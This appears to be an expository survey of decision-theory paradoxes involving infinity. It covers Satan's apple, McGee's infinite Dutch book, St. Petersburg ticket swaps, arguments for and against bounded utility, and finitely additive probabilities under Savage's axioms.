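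The principle would also excuse a kind of dithering. A man believes that Death has predicted which city he will be in the next day, Aleppo or Damascus, and will be waiting there. He starts halfway between the cities, an hour's walk from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still in the desert. Each step towards one city makes him more confident that Death is there, so under the causal theory he soon turns round. He walks back and forth for four hours before heading for the nearer city. If he could bind himself to a choice, he would pick a city and walk straight there.

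Finally, under this principle, causal decision theory's failure to recommend itself would not count against it. If Eve could choose a decision rule in advance, causal decision theory would recommend a rule that takes only the first 100 slices over causal decision theory itself.

Meacham rejects the principle because being able to bind oneself adds options, which makes it a different decision problem. A theory's good results in that problem don't excuse its bad results when binding is impossible, just as good results for omniscient people wouldn't excuse bad results for ordinary ones. A weaker principle is more plausible: if no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, the result is not a fault of any particular rule. But other rules do avoid expulsion without binding, so this principle doesn't excuse the standard theory.

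Meacham constructs one, "cohesive decision theory", in which the agent uses its initial beliefs and utilities to rank complete strategies by expected utility. A complete strategy specifies an act for every decision problem. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy specifies for its present situation, which is in effect the act it would have bound itself to perform.

Meacham notes that the rule permits Eve to stop at some point but doesn't require her to. No strategy is best, so many must count as good enough, and whichever slice she has reached, at least one of these includes taking it. She can therefore take every slice without breaking the rule by acting on a different good-enough strategy each time. Meacham regards the theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen as stricter, because under them Eve must stop where she planned to.

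Cohesive decision theory also has drawbacks in other cases. Under the theory, an alcoholic should go to a bar even though she expects to start drinking there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

### Discontinuity and money pumps

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, trace the problem to what they call discontinuity at infinity. Each choice in an infinite series seems justified, but the utility of making them all is far below the limit that the utilities approach along the way. The more slices Eve plans to take, the closer her utility gets to 1, but taking all of them is worth −9.

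Rubio notes that a weaker rule than slice-by-slice dominance, also from Bartha and colleagues, also leads Eve to take every slice. The rule forbids an action only if some alternative belongs to a plan that is better than every plan containing the action. Any plan that refuses slice 1 is worth less than 0.5, while taking slices 1 and 2 is worth 0.75, so Eve may not refuse slice 1. Once she has taken it, any plan that refuses slice 2 is worth less than 0.75, while taking the first three slices is worth 0.875. The same reasoning applies at every slice.

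Eve might hope to escape by spreading her choices over endless time. She could then eat for ever, and at no moment would she have taken infinitely many slices. Rubio answers with "St Peter's offer", another of Bartha and colleagues' examples. A new arrival at heaven's gates may choose how many days to spend there by making tick marks in an endless notebook, but has to make the marks in hell, so someone who never stops marking never leaves hell.

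Bartha and colleagues also examine solutions based on deliberative dynamics, in which an agent calculates expected utilities, revises its beliefs about what it will do, and repeats the process until the beliefs settle. The difficulty is clearest in a simpler game, where Eve has to leave only if she takes every slice, and the offers end as soon as she refuses one. By slice 11, the remaining apple is worth about 0.001. She should refuse this slice if she thinks that, after taking it, she would have more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking all the rest.

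Bartha and colleagues prove that in this game her beliefs settle only if, for every slice, she is certain that she would take it on reaching it or certain that she would refuse it. Their updating rule never changes such certainties, even when they conflict with what she should do given her beliefs, and in this game some conflict is unavoidable. If she is certain at every slice that she will eventually stop, taking the present slice is always safe, so she should never refuse. If she instead gives some probability to never stopping, that probability approaches 1 as she takes more slices, and beyond some point she should always refuse. In the original game, there is no conflict if she is certain that she will take every slice, so deliberation can settle on that habit, which is the worst she could have.

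Bartha and colleagues conclude that money-pump arguments are invalid if neither binding nor deliberative dynamics solves the problem. According to such an argument, preferences are irrational if a trader could exploit them. The usual example is someone with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and so will pay for each exchange and end up with the item they started with.

A bounded utility function represents Eve's preferences, so they are not circular, but a trader can still exploit her. Suppose the trader charges half of each slice's value. Every purchase is worth making whatever else she buys, and buying the whole apple leaves her at −9.5. If the trader then surprises her with an offer to undo the expulsion and take back the apple for a further fee of 1, she accepts and ends up where she started, but 1.5 poorer. If Eve has made no mistake, being open to exploitation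 by an infinite series of trades doesn't show that an agent's preferences are irrational. The usual money pumps against circular preferences need only a few trades, so the example doesn't rule out an argument restricted to finite series.

Bales, in *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders*, defends causal decision theory against the charge that Satan's apple shows it to be self-defeating. The charge assumes that it is irrational to carry out a foreseeable and avoidable series of choices when one prefers another available series. But Eve would prefer another series whichever one she carried out. If she took exactly 100 slices, for example, she would prefer to have taken 101. The assumption therefore makes whatever she does irrational, and gives no special reason to reject causal decision theory for leading her to take every slice. One could say instead that a series is irrational only if it leaves the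 agent worse off than at the start, as taking every slice does. Bales replies that this gives the status quo an importance it doesn't deserve.

This reply doesn't account for the size of the loss. Eve gives up almost nothing if she stops after 100 slices, but if she takes them all she ends up with about 10 less than she could have had. Someone can criticise large avoidable losses without claiming that every avoidable loss is irrational, and Meacham's rule about margins already makes such a distinction.

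### Norms on whole sequences

Arntzenius and colleagues reject the view that Eve's choices are each rational but form an irrational sequence, as they do for the choices in "Trumped". Hedden, in *Time-slice rationality*, gives a more general reason to reject it. On this view, we evaluate the rationality of a person at a time, and the relation between one person's earlier and later selves matters no more to rationality than the relation between two people. As far as rationality is concerned, Eve at slice 37 is then related to Eve at slice 38 just as one adviser is to the next.

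Hedden (2013), in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*, applies this view to sequences of choices. An agent's options at a given time are the decisions it can make then, which do not include a sequence stretching into the future. An agent can only be required to take one of its options, so there is no sequence that Eve ought to have followed. Hedden concludes that preferences are not irrational just because they lead to a sequence the agent dislikes throughout.

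*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* finds compelling reasons on both sides of this dispute. Someone who trades a banana for an apple and then trades back can end up worse off. This looks irrational, even though it is hard to say what was wrong with the person at any one time. *A paradox for supertask decision makers* (Bacon 2011) describes infinite problems in which an agent can respond rationally to any single choice but not to all of them. Eve, by contrast, can do what rationality seems to require at every slice, and doing so ruins her.

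Defenders of resolute choice hold that adopting a plan can itself be a reason to carry it out. A resolute Eve who planned to take ten slices refuses the eleventh, giving up about 0.0005, because refusing is part of a plan worth 0.999. A critic will answer that she could take the eleventh slice and be resolute from the twelfth on. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni worries that people who treat their intentions as commitments don't really get the benefits of commitment, since they could have decided otherwise.

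Arntzenius and colleagues leave more room for resolute agents than this suggests. They count an agent as binding herself if she can make a plan and make herself into someone who follows it unreflectively. An Eve who can do that stays in the Garden on either view. The remaining disagreement is about an Eve who can't. Arntzenius and colleagues regard her as unlucky, while defenders of resolute choice regard her as irrational.

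## Bets and tickets when utility has no upper limit

Eve's utilities all lay between −10 and 1, and her trouble came from having infinitely many slices to choose from. If utility has no upper limit, an infinite series of bets can ruin an agent in much the same way, and lottery tickets can do it with only two decisions.

### McGee's bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who takes them all. In *An Airtight Dutch Book* (1999), Vann McGee described one with infinitely many bets, each of which looks favourable. Arntzenius and colleagues give a version in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The agent's utility is linear in dollars, and the states are the possible times of the first tails.

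| | Toss 1 (1/2) | Toss 2 (1/4) | Toss 3 (1/8) | Toss 4 (1/16) | Never (0) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −10 | +21 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −22 | +45 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Bet 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −46 | 0 | 0.03125 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | ... |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

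The first bet is worth 3/2 = 1.5, because its loss has probability zero. The second is worth −4/2 + 9/4 = 0.25 and the third −10/4 + 21/8 = 0.125. Each later bet is worth half as much as the one before, so every bet has a positive expected value. But no matter when the first tails comes up, the gain on one bet is $1 less than the loss on the next, so an agent that takes every bet loses $1 in every state. Refusing them all therefore dominates taking them all.

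The bets' expected values sum to 2, but the expected value of taking all the bets together is −1. To see why, suppose the agent takes only the first ten bets. It loses $1 with a probability of about 99.8%, breaks even with probability 1/1,024 and gains $3,069 with probability 1/1,024. The expected value is about 2 only because of that one large gain. Taking the eleventh bet turns this gain into a loss of $1 and creates a larger gain one toss later. With infinitely many bets, a later bet cancels each gain.

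We can swap a sum and an expectation if the expected absolute values of the bets have a finite sum. Here the second bet has an expected absolute value of 4/2 + 9/4 = 4.25, and the values for later bets approach 6, so the sum is infinite. Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, points to another sufficient condition, that the running totals all stay within some fixed limit. McGee's bets fail this condition too, because the possible gains grow without limit.

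Bounded utility blocks the construction. Suppose an agent's utility equals its winnings up to $1,000 and doesn't rise beyond that. The agent takes the first eight bets, the last of which can win $765. The ninth bet would turn that $765 into a loss of $1, with probability 1/256, in exchange for a gain of $1,533 with probability 1/512. The agent values $1,533 at only 1,000, so the bet would change its expected utility by −766/256 + 1,000/512, or about −1.04, and the agent refuses it.

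The same happens with any bounded utility function that rises with money. If each bet raised the agent's expected utility, given the bets it already held, its expected utilities would start above the utility of $0 and keep rising. Because utility is bounded, they would have to converge to the utility of losing $1, which is the result of taking every bet. A rising sequence can't converge to a value below its starting point, so the agent must refuse at least one bet.

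Arntzenius and colleagues give an agent with linear utility the same advice they gave Eve. If it has to choose all its bets at once, it should compare whole sets of bets. The first N bets together are worth 2 − 1/2ᴺ, so no set is best, but the first ten come within 0.001 of the limit. Some sets, such as the odd-numbered bets, have no expected value. Adding these one bet at a time gives about 1.67, but adding their payoffs one state at a time gives the series 1.5 − 2.5 + 2.63 − 2.88 + ..., which does not converge.

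Arntzenius and colleagues deny that unbounded utility causes the problem. They imagine infinitely many people who take one bet each. Everyone has a positive expected gain, yet the group is certain to lose $1. If the bets are split into $1 pieces and each piece goes to a different person, each person risks $1 to gain more than $2. The loss is at most twice as likely as the gain, so the bet is favourable even to someone with bounded utility, provided that utility is linear for small sums.

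Chance isn't needed either. Suppose people numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on stand in a line, and each person n after the first gives $n to the person before them. Everyone receives $1 more than they give. These examples show that infinite sums can produce paradoxical results even when each person's stakes are small. But they require infinitely many people and an unlimited supply of money, so they don't show that McGee's bets could be used against a single agent with bounded utility.

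### Swapping one St. Petersburg ticket for another

A St. Petersburg ticket pays $2ⁿ if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n. Each n adds 2ⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, even though the ticket always pays a finite amount.

Suppose an agent with linear utility can take ticket A or ticket B, which depend on separate coins. It takes A and learns that A pays $16. The seller then offers to replace A with B for $100. The agent accepts, giving up $116 in total, because B has an infinite expected value. It would also swap if A paid a million dollars, or any other amount.

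The plan "take A, then swap" therefore yields exactly $100 less in every state than taking B at once. This problem requires only infinitely many states and a utility function without an upper limit. The agent makes just two decisions, so the problem doesn't depend on endless time or infinitely many choices.

An agent that foresees the swap can avoid the loss by taking B at the start. In *Infinite Prospects*, Russell and Isaacs (2020) describe a variant in which this agent also loses money. The agent already owns A. Someone will tell it what A pays and then offer to swap A for B at a price of $100, unless the agent pays $50 to prevent this.

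| Plan | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Pay to avoid the meeting | A − 50 |
| Meet and keep A | A |
| Meet and swap whatever A pays | B − 100 |

The agent predicts that it would swap A for B − 100 after any news about A, so it values the meeting at B − 100. Before it learns anything, A and B are equally good, so it prefers A − 50 to B − 100 and pays $50 to skip the meeting. It does this to keep itself from swapping, but the plan is dominated, because meeting and keeping A would leave it $50 richer in every state.

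Learning what ticket A pays would be useful if its expected value were finite. Suppose a ticket pays nothing if the coin doesn't land heads within 200 tosses, which makes its expected value $200. If a swap costs $100, an agent should swap after learning that A pays $64 or less, and keep A after learning that it pays $128 or more. Being able to look before deciding is worth about $92. An average can't exceed every number that went into it, so a ticket with a finite expected value always has some payoff that its owner would keep. A full St. Petersburg ticket has no such payoff.

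This case also bears on the claim that every Bayes strategy is undominated. The agent's prior gives positive probability to every pair of tosses on which the two coins might first land heads. This would normally ensure that no Bayes strategy is dominated, but the proof requires finite expected utilities, and every plan in the table has infinite expected utility. If infinity counts as a value, all three plans tie for the maximum, so paying to avoid the meeting is a Bayes strategy even though keeping A dominates it. If infinity doesn't count, expected utility theory can't choose between the plans, although dominance still favours keeping A over paying to avoid the meeting.

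Risk aversion doesn't rule out infinite expected utility. An agent with logarithmic utility gives an ordinary St. Petersburg ticket a finite value, but its utility still has no upper limit, so a ticket that pays 2 to the power 2ⁿ dollars if the first heads lands on toss n has infinite expected utility.

### Two tickets to paradise

Arntzenius and colleagues give an example in which each swap has a finite expected gain. Ticket A pays $1 with probability 1/8, $2 with probability 7/32, $4 with probability 21/128 and so on. From $2 upwards, each doubling of the prize multiplies its probability by 3/4. If A pays $1, ticket B pays $2. Otherwise, B pays twice as much as A with probability 3/7 and half as much with probability 4/7.

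If A pays some amount x above $1, the expected value of B is

3/7 × 2x + 4/7 × x/2 = 8x/7,

so giving up A for B is worth x/7 on average, and paying a cent to swap is a good deal. But the two tickets are related symmetrically. Someone who knows what B pays has the same reason to pay a cent to swap back to A. An agent that accepts both deals ends up where it started, 2 cents poorer.

In one version, two friends sit in separate rooms and make one decision each. They will share their winnings, so they want the same outcome. One learns what A pays and may spend a cent to add B − A to their account. The other learns what B pays and may spend a cent to add A − B. Whatever they learn, each expects to gain by paying, but if both pay, they are certain to lose 2 cents between them.

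Their judgments conflict because B − A has no definite expected value before anyone looks. If we group the possibilities by the value of A, B is the better choice in every group, but if we group them by the value of B, A is the better choice in every group. Arntzenius and colleagues regard the friends as rational but unable to bind themselves to an agreement.

### The sure-thing principle with infinitely many cases

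Russell and Isaacs draw a different conclusion, starting from Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose we divide the possibilities into finitely many cases. If an agent likes one option at least as much as another in every case, and strictly more in some case with positive probability, it should prefer the first option overall. The countable version allows infinitely many cases, each with positive probability.

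The owner of a St. Petersburg ticket violates the countable version of the principle. Given any value of either ticket, A or B, the owner prefers the other, so the principle would require the owner to prefer each ticket to the other.

According to Russell and Isaacs, some of the best arguments for the finite principle apply just as well to the countable one. People who violate either can end up with dominated plans, pay to avoid information, or reject advice they know to be well informed. Suppose the owner of ticket A has a friend with the same beliefs and utilities, who has learned what A pays and may say only whether to swap. The friend will recommend paying $100 to swap, whatever A pays. But the owner, who hasn't looked, thinks paying to exchange one unknown ticket for an equally good one would waste money.

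Arntzenius and colleagues could give two replies, and Russell and Isaacs answer both. The first is that an agent isn't at fault for choosing a dominated strategy if every strategy is dominated. That reply works for Eve, but here "meet and keep A", which is itself undominated, dominates paying to avoid the meeting. The second reply is that each decision is rational and the agent merely can't bind itself. This reply doesn't depend on infinity, so it would also excuse someone who violated the finite principle. Anyone who relies on it loses one of the main arguments for expected utility theory in ordinary cases.

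Russell and Isaacs also class McGee's bets among the problems in which every strategy is dominated, but this isn't quite right if we compare payoffs state by state. The first ten bets yield far more than the first eleven if the first tails comes on toss 10, so neither set dominates the other. Still, for every finite set of bets, another set has a higher expected value, and this is enough to separate McGee's problem from the exchange of tickets.

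The argument from exchanges doesn't show that utility must be bounded. Russell and Isaacs describe a woman who can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay home, and who regards the aquarium as infinitely better than the park. She always prefers a higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the park only when those chances are equal. Her preferences satisfy the countable principle, even though real numbers can't represent them.

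The principle instead rules out an infinite series of options in which each is at least twice as good as the last, relative to some baseline. Russell and Isaacs prove that, for complete and transitive preferences over lotteries with countably many outcomes, the lottery form of the principle holds exactly when the preferences can be represented by lists of bounded utilities. The agent compares lotteries by the expected value of the first entry in the list, and uses each later entry only if all the earlier ones tie.

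They end by doubting their own premise, because some preferences that violate it seem reasonable. They find the arguments for the premise strong, but say they are "not sure what to think."

### Christiano's impossibility results

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, reaches a contradiction without assuming expected utility theory. The first result concerns an agent with preferences over all probability distributions on some set of outcomes. The preferences need not be complete or transitive, and no utility function has to represent them. Three conditions can't all hold:

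1. Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
2. Unbounded utilities: there is a baseline X₀ and an infinite series of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₃, ..., such that the agent would always rather toss a fair coin between X₀ and the next outcome than have the present one for certain. This includes preferring a toss between X₀ and X₁ to X₀ itself.
3. Dominance: replacing every part of a mixture of lotteries with something better makes the whole mixture better, even if it has infinitely many parts.

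The proof uses a lottery L that gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with probability 1/4, X₂ with probability 1/8 and so on. Replacing any outcome with a fair coin toss between X₀ and the next outcome is an improvement by the second condition, so replacing them all produces a lottery better than L by the third. But the new lottery again gives X₀ with probability 1/2, X₁ with 1/4, X₂ with 1/8 and so on, so it is identical to L. L is therefore better than itself, which contradicts antisymmetry.

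If outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a weaker form of dominance is enough for a contradiction. It says that a mixture is better than a fixed outcome if every part of the mixture is, and likewise for "worse". For example, suppose a lottery has prizes with utilities 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. If we pair the first prize with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, the pairs have average utilities of −1/3, −3 and so on. Every pair is worse than nothing, so the lottery is too. If we instead leave the first prize alone and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, the averages are 1, 9 and so on. Every part is then better than nothing, so the lottery is also better than nothing.

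A further version uses indifference instead of dominance. It assumes that preferences are transitive, that an even mixture of a worse and a better lottery lies strictly between them, and that if several lotteries are each exactly as good as some outcome, a mixture of them is too. The prizes are 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, with the same probabilities. If we pair the prizes from the start, each pair averages 0, so the whole lottery is exactly as good as getting nothing. If we instead set the first prize aside and pair the rest, the rest is worth 0 and the first prize is worth more, so the whole lottery is better than getting nothing.

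Christiano thinks the easiest response is to reject unbounded utilities, but notes that people can't simply choose what they care about. An agent that treats all infinitely good lotteries as incomparable is indifferent to receiving an extra dollar in every state. Ignoring small probabilities violates dominance even in finite mixtures. Christiano suggests that someone committed to unbounded utilities give up representing uncertainty with probabilities, which would leave them without a prior for maximising expected utility.

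### Whether to bound utility

Savage's axioms for expected utility imply that utility is bounded. They require an agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. If utility were unbounded, some of these assignments would be St. Petersburg tickets with infinite value, which the axioms rule out. An agent that satisfies all of Savage's axioms therefore never regards every bet in McGee's series as an improvement.

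Bounding utility has a drawback when the stakes are large. Suppose an agent values a life of n more years at n/(n + 1,000), which rises towards 1 as n grows. A life of 99,000 more years is worth 0.99. The agent would rather have those years for certain than take a gamble with a 98.9% chance of living as long as it liked and a 1.1% chance of dying at once. Any bound leads to some trade-off of this kind, though perhaps only at very long lifespans.

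Arntzenius and colleagues reject a bound on utility because of an imaginary Methuselah. However small a probability p is, there is some number of extra years for which he would prefer a chance p of living them to $1 for certain. His preferences seem coherent, but they require unbounded utility because, if a dollar is worth 1, the extra years must be worth more than 1/p, and p can be as small as one likes. McGee, whom Russell and Isaacs quote, also found it "altogether unreasonable" to require a bound. A bound would commit a person to giving up a thousand years of happiness, starting at some sufficiently distant date, for a chocolate bar today.

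An upper limit on utility can also seem intuitive, since it seems foolish to pay a lot for a tiny chance of a huge reward. Russell and Isaacs distrust this intuition because people judge large numbers badly. They cite an experiment in which people were willing to pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. This difficulty with large numbers might also affect intuitions about Methuselah.

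In a discussion of whether many tiny harms could outweigh one great harm, Neel Krishnaswami argued that McGee's result forces utility to be bounded. Total harm then can't be a simple sum over people, since adding enough people would exceed any bound. Yudkowsky replied in *Trust in Bayes* (2008) that the expected value of taking every bet isn't the limit of the expected values of taking finitely many, so the rational choice in the infinite game need not be the limit of the rational choices in the finite ones. He compared the problem to being offered any whole number of dollars you name. There is no best number to name, but that isn't a reason to refuse to name one or to stop wanting more money.

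Krishnaswami answered that being able to swap sums and expectations is what makes it safe to choose by expected value. An agent that gives up this property can't keep using expected utility to judge bets one at a time. Yudkowsky is right about an agent that chooses a whole set of bets, since it can take a large finite number and do well. But this doesn't rescue the rule that McGee's example refutes, which is to accept every bet with a positive expected value.

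Yudkowsky objected that bounding utility wouldn't be enough, because an agent could still put off taking a growing prize forever, even if the prize's value never exceeded $1. Krishnaswami accepted that a further condition, such as discounting, is needed when time is endless.

Another repair leaves utility unbounded and restricts the lotteries that the agent considers. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker, 1993) uses a condition called truncation-continuity to remove the bound from Savage's theorem and several others. Roughly, under this condition, cutting off an option's extreme outcomes far enough out doesn't reverse a strict preference. The theory then covers any distribution with a finite mean, including normal distributions, but not St. Petersburg tickets.

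Several readers of Christiano's post proposed that an agent could allow extremely good and bad outcomes, provided it thought them unlikely enough for every expected utility to be finite. Such an agent could still mix lotteries, but only finitely many at a time. Christiano doubts that this describes our situation. If the amount of good at stake has no upper limit, the expected number of future happy people may itself be infinite. Even a small probability of facing a St. Petersburg lottery makes the expected utility of a decision infinite.

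One reader argued that an agent with a universal prior, like the one AIXI uses, cannot satisfy the restriction if its utility function is computable and unbounded. A program can then simulate a St. Petersburg game whose prizes have ever greater utility. The universal prior gives that program a positive weight, so the agent's expected utility is infinite before it has learned anything.

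## Probabilities that are only finitely additive

Bounding utility protects an agent from McGee's bets and from swapping St. Petersburg tickets, provided its probabilities are countably additive. If they are only finitely additive, an agent with bounded utility can be indifferent between two strategies even though one dominates the other. It can also accept infinitely many small, individually favourable bets that together lose money in every state.

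Suppose the state is a positive whole number and the agent considers all such numbers equally likely. Each number must have probability zero, because equal positive probabilities would eventually add up to more than 1. Countable additivity would then make the total probability zero, but finite additivity allows it to be 1. Stinchcombe (1997), in *Countably Additive Subjective Probabilities*, constructs such a prior from the uniform distributions on the first n numbers. If a set's share of the first n numbers approaches a limit as n grows, that limit is the set's probability. The even numbers therefore get probability 1/2, the multiples of 7 get 1/7, and every finite set gets zero. For some sets the share has no limit, but a general theorem ensures that the prior can assign them probabilities consistently.

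In state n, let act A pay 1/n and act B pay nothing, with utility equal to the payoff. A is better in every state, but both acts have an expected utility of zero. For any whole number k:

1. The first k states have a total probability of zero, so A's payoffs there add nothing to its expected utility.
2. In every later state A pays less than 1/k, so those states add at most 1/k.
3. A's expected utility is therefore at most 1/k for every k, and since it can't be negative, it is zero.

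If the agent must choose between A and B, then B is a Bayes strategy under this prior, even though A dominates it. The usual proof that this can't happen requires a fixed margin by which A is better with positive probability. No such margin exists here, because A beats B by more than 1/k only in the first k − 1 states, which together have probability zero.

Stinchcombe remarks that, intuitively, this is "not very much dominance", since A's advantage is smaller than any given amount with probability 1. That advantage is measured in utility, and the advantage in money can be large. Suppose an agent's utility for w dollars is w/(w + 1), which never reaches 1. One act pays n dollars in state n and another pays n + 1,000. Each pays more than any given sum with probability 1, so both have an expected utility of 1, and the agent is indifferent between them even though the second pays $1,000 more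 in every state.

### Why Savage's agents have such probabilities

Some statisticians choose finitely additive priors to make the usual estimate of an unknown mean count as a Bayes estimate. Savage's theorem derives such probabilities from assumptions about an agent's preferences between acts, which assign a consequence to every state. If the preferences satisfy seven postulates, there are a probability and a bounded utility function such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

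Two features of the theory prevent this probability from being countably additive. The postulates imply that any event can be split in any proportion, so a single state, which can't be split, must have probability zero. Savage also counts every set of states as an event, so every set has a probability. If there are countably many states, countable additivity would make the total probability zero.

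With uncountably many states, whether the probability can be countably additive depends on set theory. Wakker (1993), in *Clarification of some mathematical misunderstandings about Savage’s foundations of statistics, 1954*, notes that it can't be if the continuum hypothesis is true. The hypothesis is that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, and it can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms. Without it, the question is open, but Wakker notes that there is no constructive way to obtain a countably additive probability of this kind.

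Wakker also gives a countable example that satisfies all of Savage's postulates. The state is a fraction between 0 and 1, and the probability that it lies in an interval is the interval's length. We can number all the fractions and define an act that pays 1/n if the nth fraction comes up. The expected utility of this act is again zero.

### Strict dominance and Savage's postulates

One act stochastically dominates another if, for every amount, it is at least as likely to pay more than that amount, and for some amount it is more likely to. A stochastically dominates B because A is certain to pay more than 0 and B is certain not to. Wakker (1993), in *Savage's Axioms Usually Imply Violation of Strict Stochastic Dominance*, showed that agents who satisfy Savage's axioms usually fail to prefer some act to one that it stochastically dominates. This happens whenever the possible utilities include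 an interval and the probability is, loosely speaking, constructive.

Two weaker principles always hold. The agent never strictly prefers a dominated act to one that dominates it, and strict dominance holds between acts with finitely many outcomes. With finitely many outcomes, there is a smallest possible gain d, so an improvement with positive probability p raises expected utility by at least pd, which is greater than zero.

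Wakker and Stinchcombe gave particular examples of ties. Li (2026), in *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, reports a proof with Jingni Yang that such ties arise for every agent who satisfies Savage's postulates on a countable state space. The proof concerns consequences that can be any number in some interval, such as the sums from $0 to $1. In this setting, no preferences satisfy both Savage's postulates and strict dominance, which requires the agent to prefer an act that is at least as good in every state and better throughout some event of positive probability.

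The proof uses an event of positive probability that divides into a sequence of pieces, each with probability zero. On a countable state space, the single states are such pieces. The proof starts with an act that pays the same amount everywhere and improves it on every piece, with utility gains that shrink towards zero along the sequence. For every k, the first k pieces add nothing to expected utility, and the rest add at most the gain on piece k + 1. The improved act therefore has the same expected utility as the original. The only other requirement is that utility doesn't jump just above the original amount. A rising utility function has at most countably many jumps, so a suitable amount always exists.

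The result also holds on uncountable state spaces under the axiom of constructibility, an optional axiom that admits only sets built in stages by explicit definitions. The hard part is showing that the pieces exist. If they didn't, every countable union of events with probability zero would also have probability zero. For a probability defined on all sets of states, this would require an infinite set with properties that the axiom rules out.

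In *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026), Li and Yang list five conditions that block the construction:

- **Countable additivity.** Pieces with probability zero then can't add up to an event with positive probability.
- **An explicit dominance axiom.** This forbids the ties directly, but on a countable state space one of Savage's postulates then has to go.
- **Fewer acts.** Acts with finitely many outcomes are safe, for example.
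- **Fewer consequences.** The gains in utility must not be able to shrink towards zero. Allowing only whole dollars is not enough if there is no largest sum, as the $1,000 example shows.
- **Fewer states.** With finitely many states the problem disappears, but Savage's postulates require infinitely many.

Indifference between A and B does not by itself make the agent exploitable. Wakker says that one can make a book against the agent, because it is willing to exchange A for B, which is certain to be worse. Li says that the tie is not a money pump, and that exploiting the agent would require further assumptions about how it trades. An agent that accepts every exchange it is indifferent about would exchange A for B without compensation, but its preferences also allow it to refuse. A trader would have to add something to B to make the agent strictly prefer the exchange. If the payoffs are in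 dollars and the trader adds a cent, B becomes better than A in every state after the hundredth, so A no longer dominates it.

### Can God pick an integer at random?

With infinitely many bets, an agent can lose money by following its strict preferences. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God will pick one of infinitely many numbered planets, and that the Archangel Gabriel thinks each is equally likely. Satan offers a bet on every planet. On bet n, Gabriel pays $2 if God picks planet n and otherwise receives $1/2ⁿ.

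| | Planet 1 | Planet 2 | Planet 3 | Planet 4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bet 2 | +0.25 | −2 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bet 3 | +0.125 | +0.125 | −2 | +0.125 | 0.125 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... | ... | ... |
| All bets | −1.5 | −1.25 | −1.125 | −1.0625 | −1 |

Gabriel considers every bet favourable because he gives each planet zero or infinitesimal probability. But if he accepts them all, he is certain to lose $2 on one bet and win less than $1 in total on the others. Refusing all the bets therefore dominates accepting them all.

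McGee's bets needed unlimited stakes, but here Gabriel's running total stays between −$2 and $1. Even so, the bets' expected values sum to 1 while the expected value of taking them all is −1, which couldn't happen under a countably additive prior.

Giving every number a positive probability isn't enough to prevent such losses. Liu (2020), in *Countable Additivity, Idealisation, and Conceptual Realism*, works through an example by Ernest Adams in which number n has probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. These probabilities add up to only 1/2, and a uniform prior supplies the other half. Gamble n pays 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ whatever happens but costs, say, 0.75 if the number is n. Its expected value is a quarter of 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so it is worth taking, but all the gambles together pay 0.5 and cost 0.75. An agent with these probabilities would never be indifferent between A and B, since an improvement in any single state raises its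 expected utility, but it still loses 0.25 for certain if it judges the gambles one at a time.

Lopez-Wild describes a simpler book that works against any probability that is finitely but not countably additive. Gabriel, for example, pays $1 for a ticket that returns $1 if God picks any planet. He also gives away a ticket for each of the infinitely many planets, which pays $1 if God picks that planet. Given his prior, he considers every transaction fair, but one of the tickets he gave away must win, so he loses $1.

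Arntzenius and colleagues advise Gabriel, as they do Eve, to accept a large finite number of offers. The first ten bets bring in about $0.999 with probability 1 under his prior. They deny that his vulnerability shows he is irrational. A Dutch book argument assumes that someone who considers each bet favourable is committed to considering the whole package favourable. In Satan's apple, that assumption fails for infinitely many deals even without uncertainty, so they see no reason to expect it to hold for infinitely many bets.

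Lopez-Wild replies that an agent can avoid some infinite books and not others. A theorem of the statistician David Freedman shows that if the running totals of a series of bets must stay within a fixed limit, a bookmaker can exploit an agent exactly when the agent's probabilities are not countably additive. McGee's bets can exploit anyone with linear utility, so falling for them doesn't show irrationality, but Gabriel could have avoided his loss by having different beliefs. The argument covers only bets whose payoffs add up, which Eve's don't, and countably additive beliefs don't help her.

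### Paying to switch and paying to switch back

In *A Conflict Between Finite Additivity and Avoiding Dutch Book*, Seidenfeld and Schervish (1983) give an example that needs only two trades, so the objection that nobody ever faces infinitely many bets does not apply to it. As Stinchcombe presents it, the example builds on one by Lester Dubins. Someone tosses a fair coin and then picks a whole number. After tails, the probability of number n is 1/2ⁿ. After heads, it is only half as much, because half the probability goes to a uniform prior that gives each number zero. Seeing any number therefore raises the agent's probability of tails from 1/2 to 2/3.

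Suppose the agent owns a ticket worth 60 after tails and 0 after heads, and can exchange it for a certain 35. Before seeing the number, it values the ticket at 30, so it will pay 4 to make the exchange. After seeing any number, it values the ticket at 40, so it will pay 4 to reverse the exchange. Whatever the coin and the number were, it ends up with the original ticket and 8 less, so keeping the ticket throughout dominates this plan.

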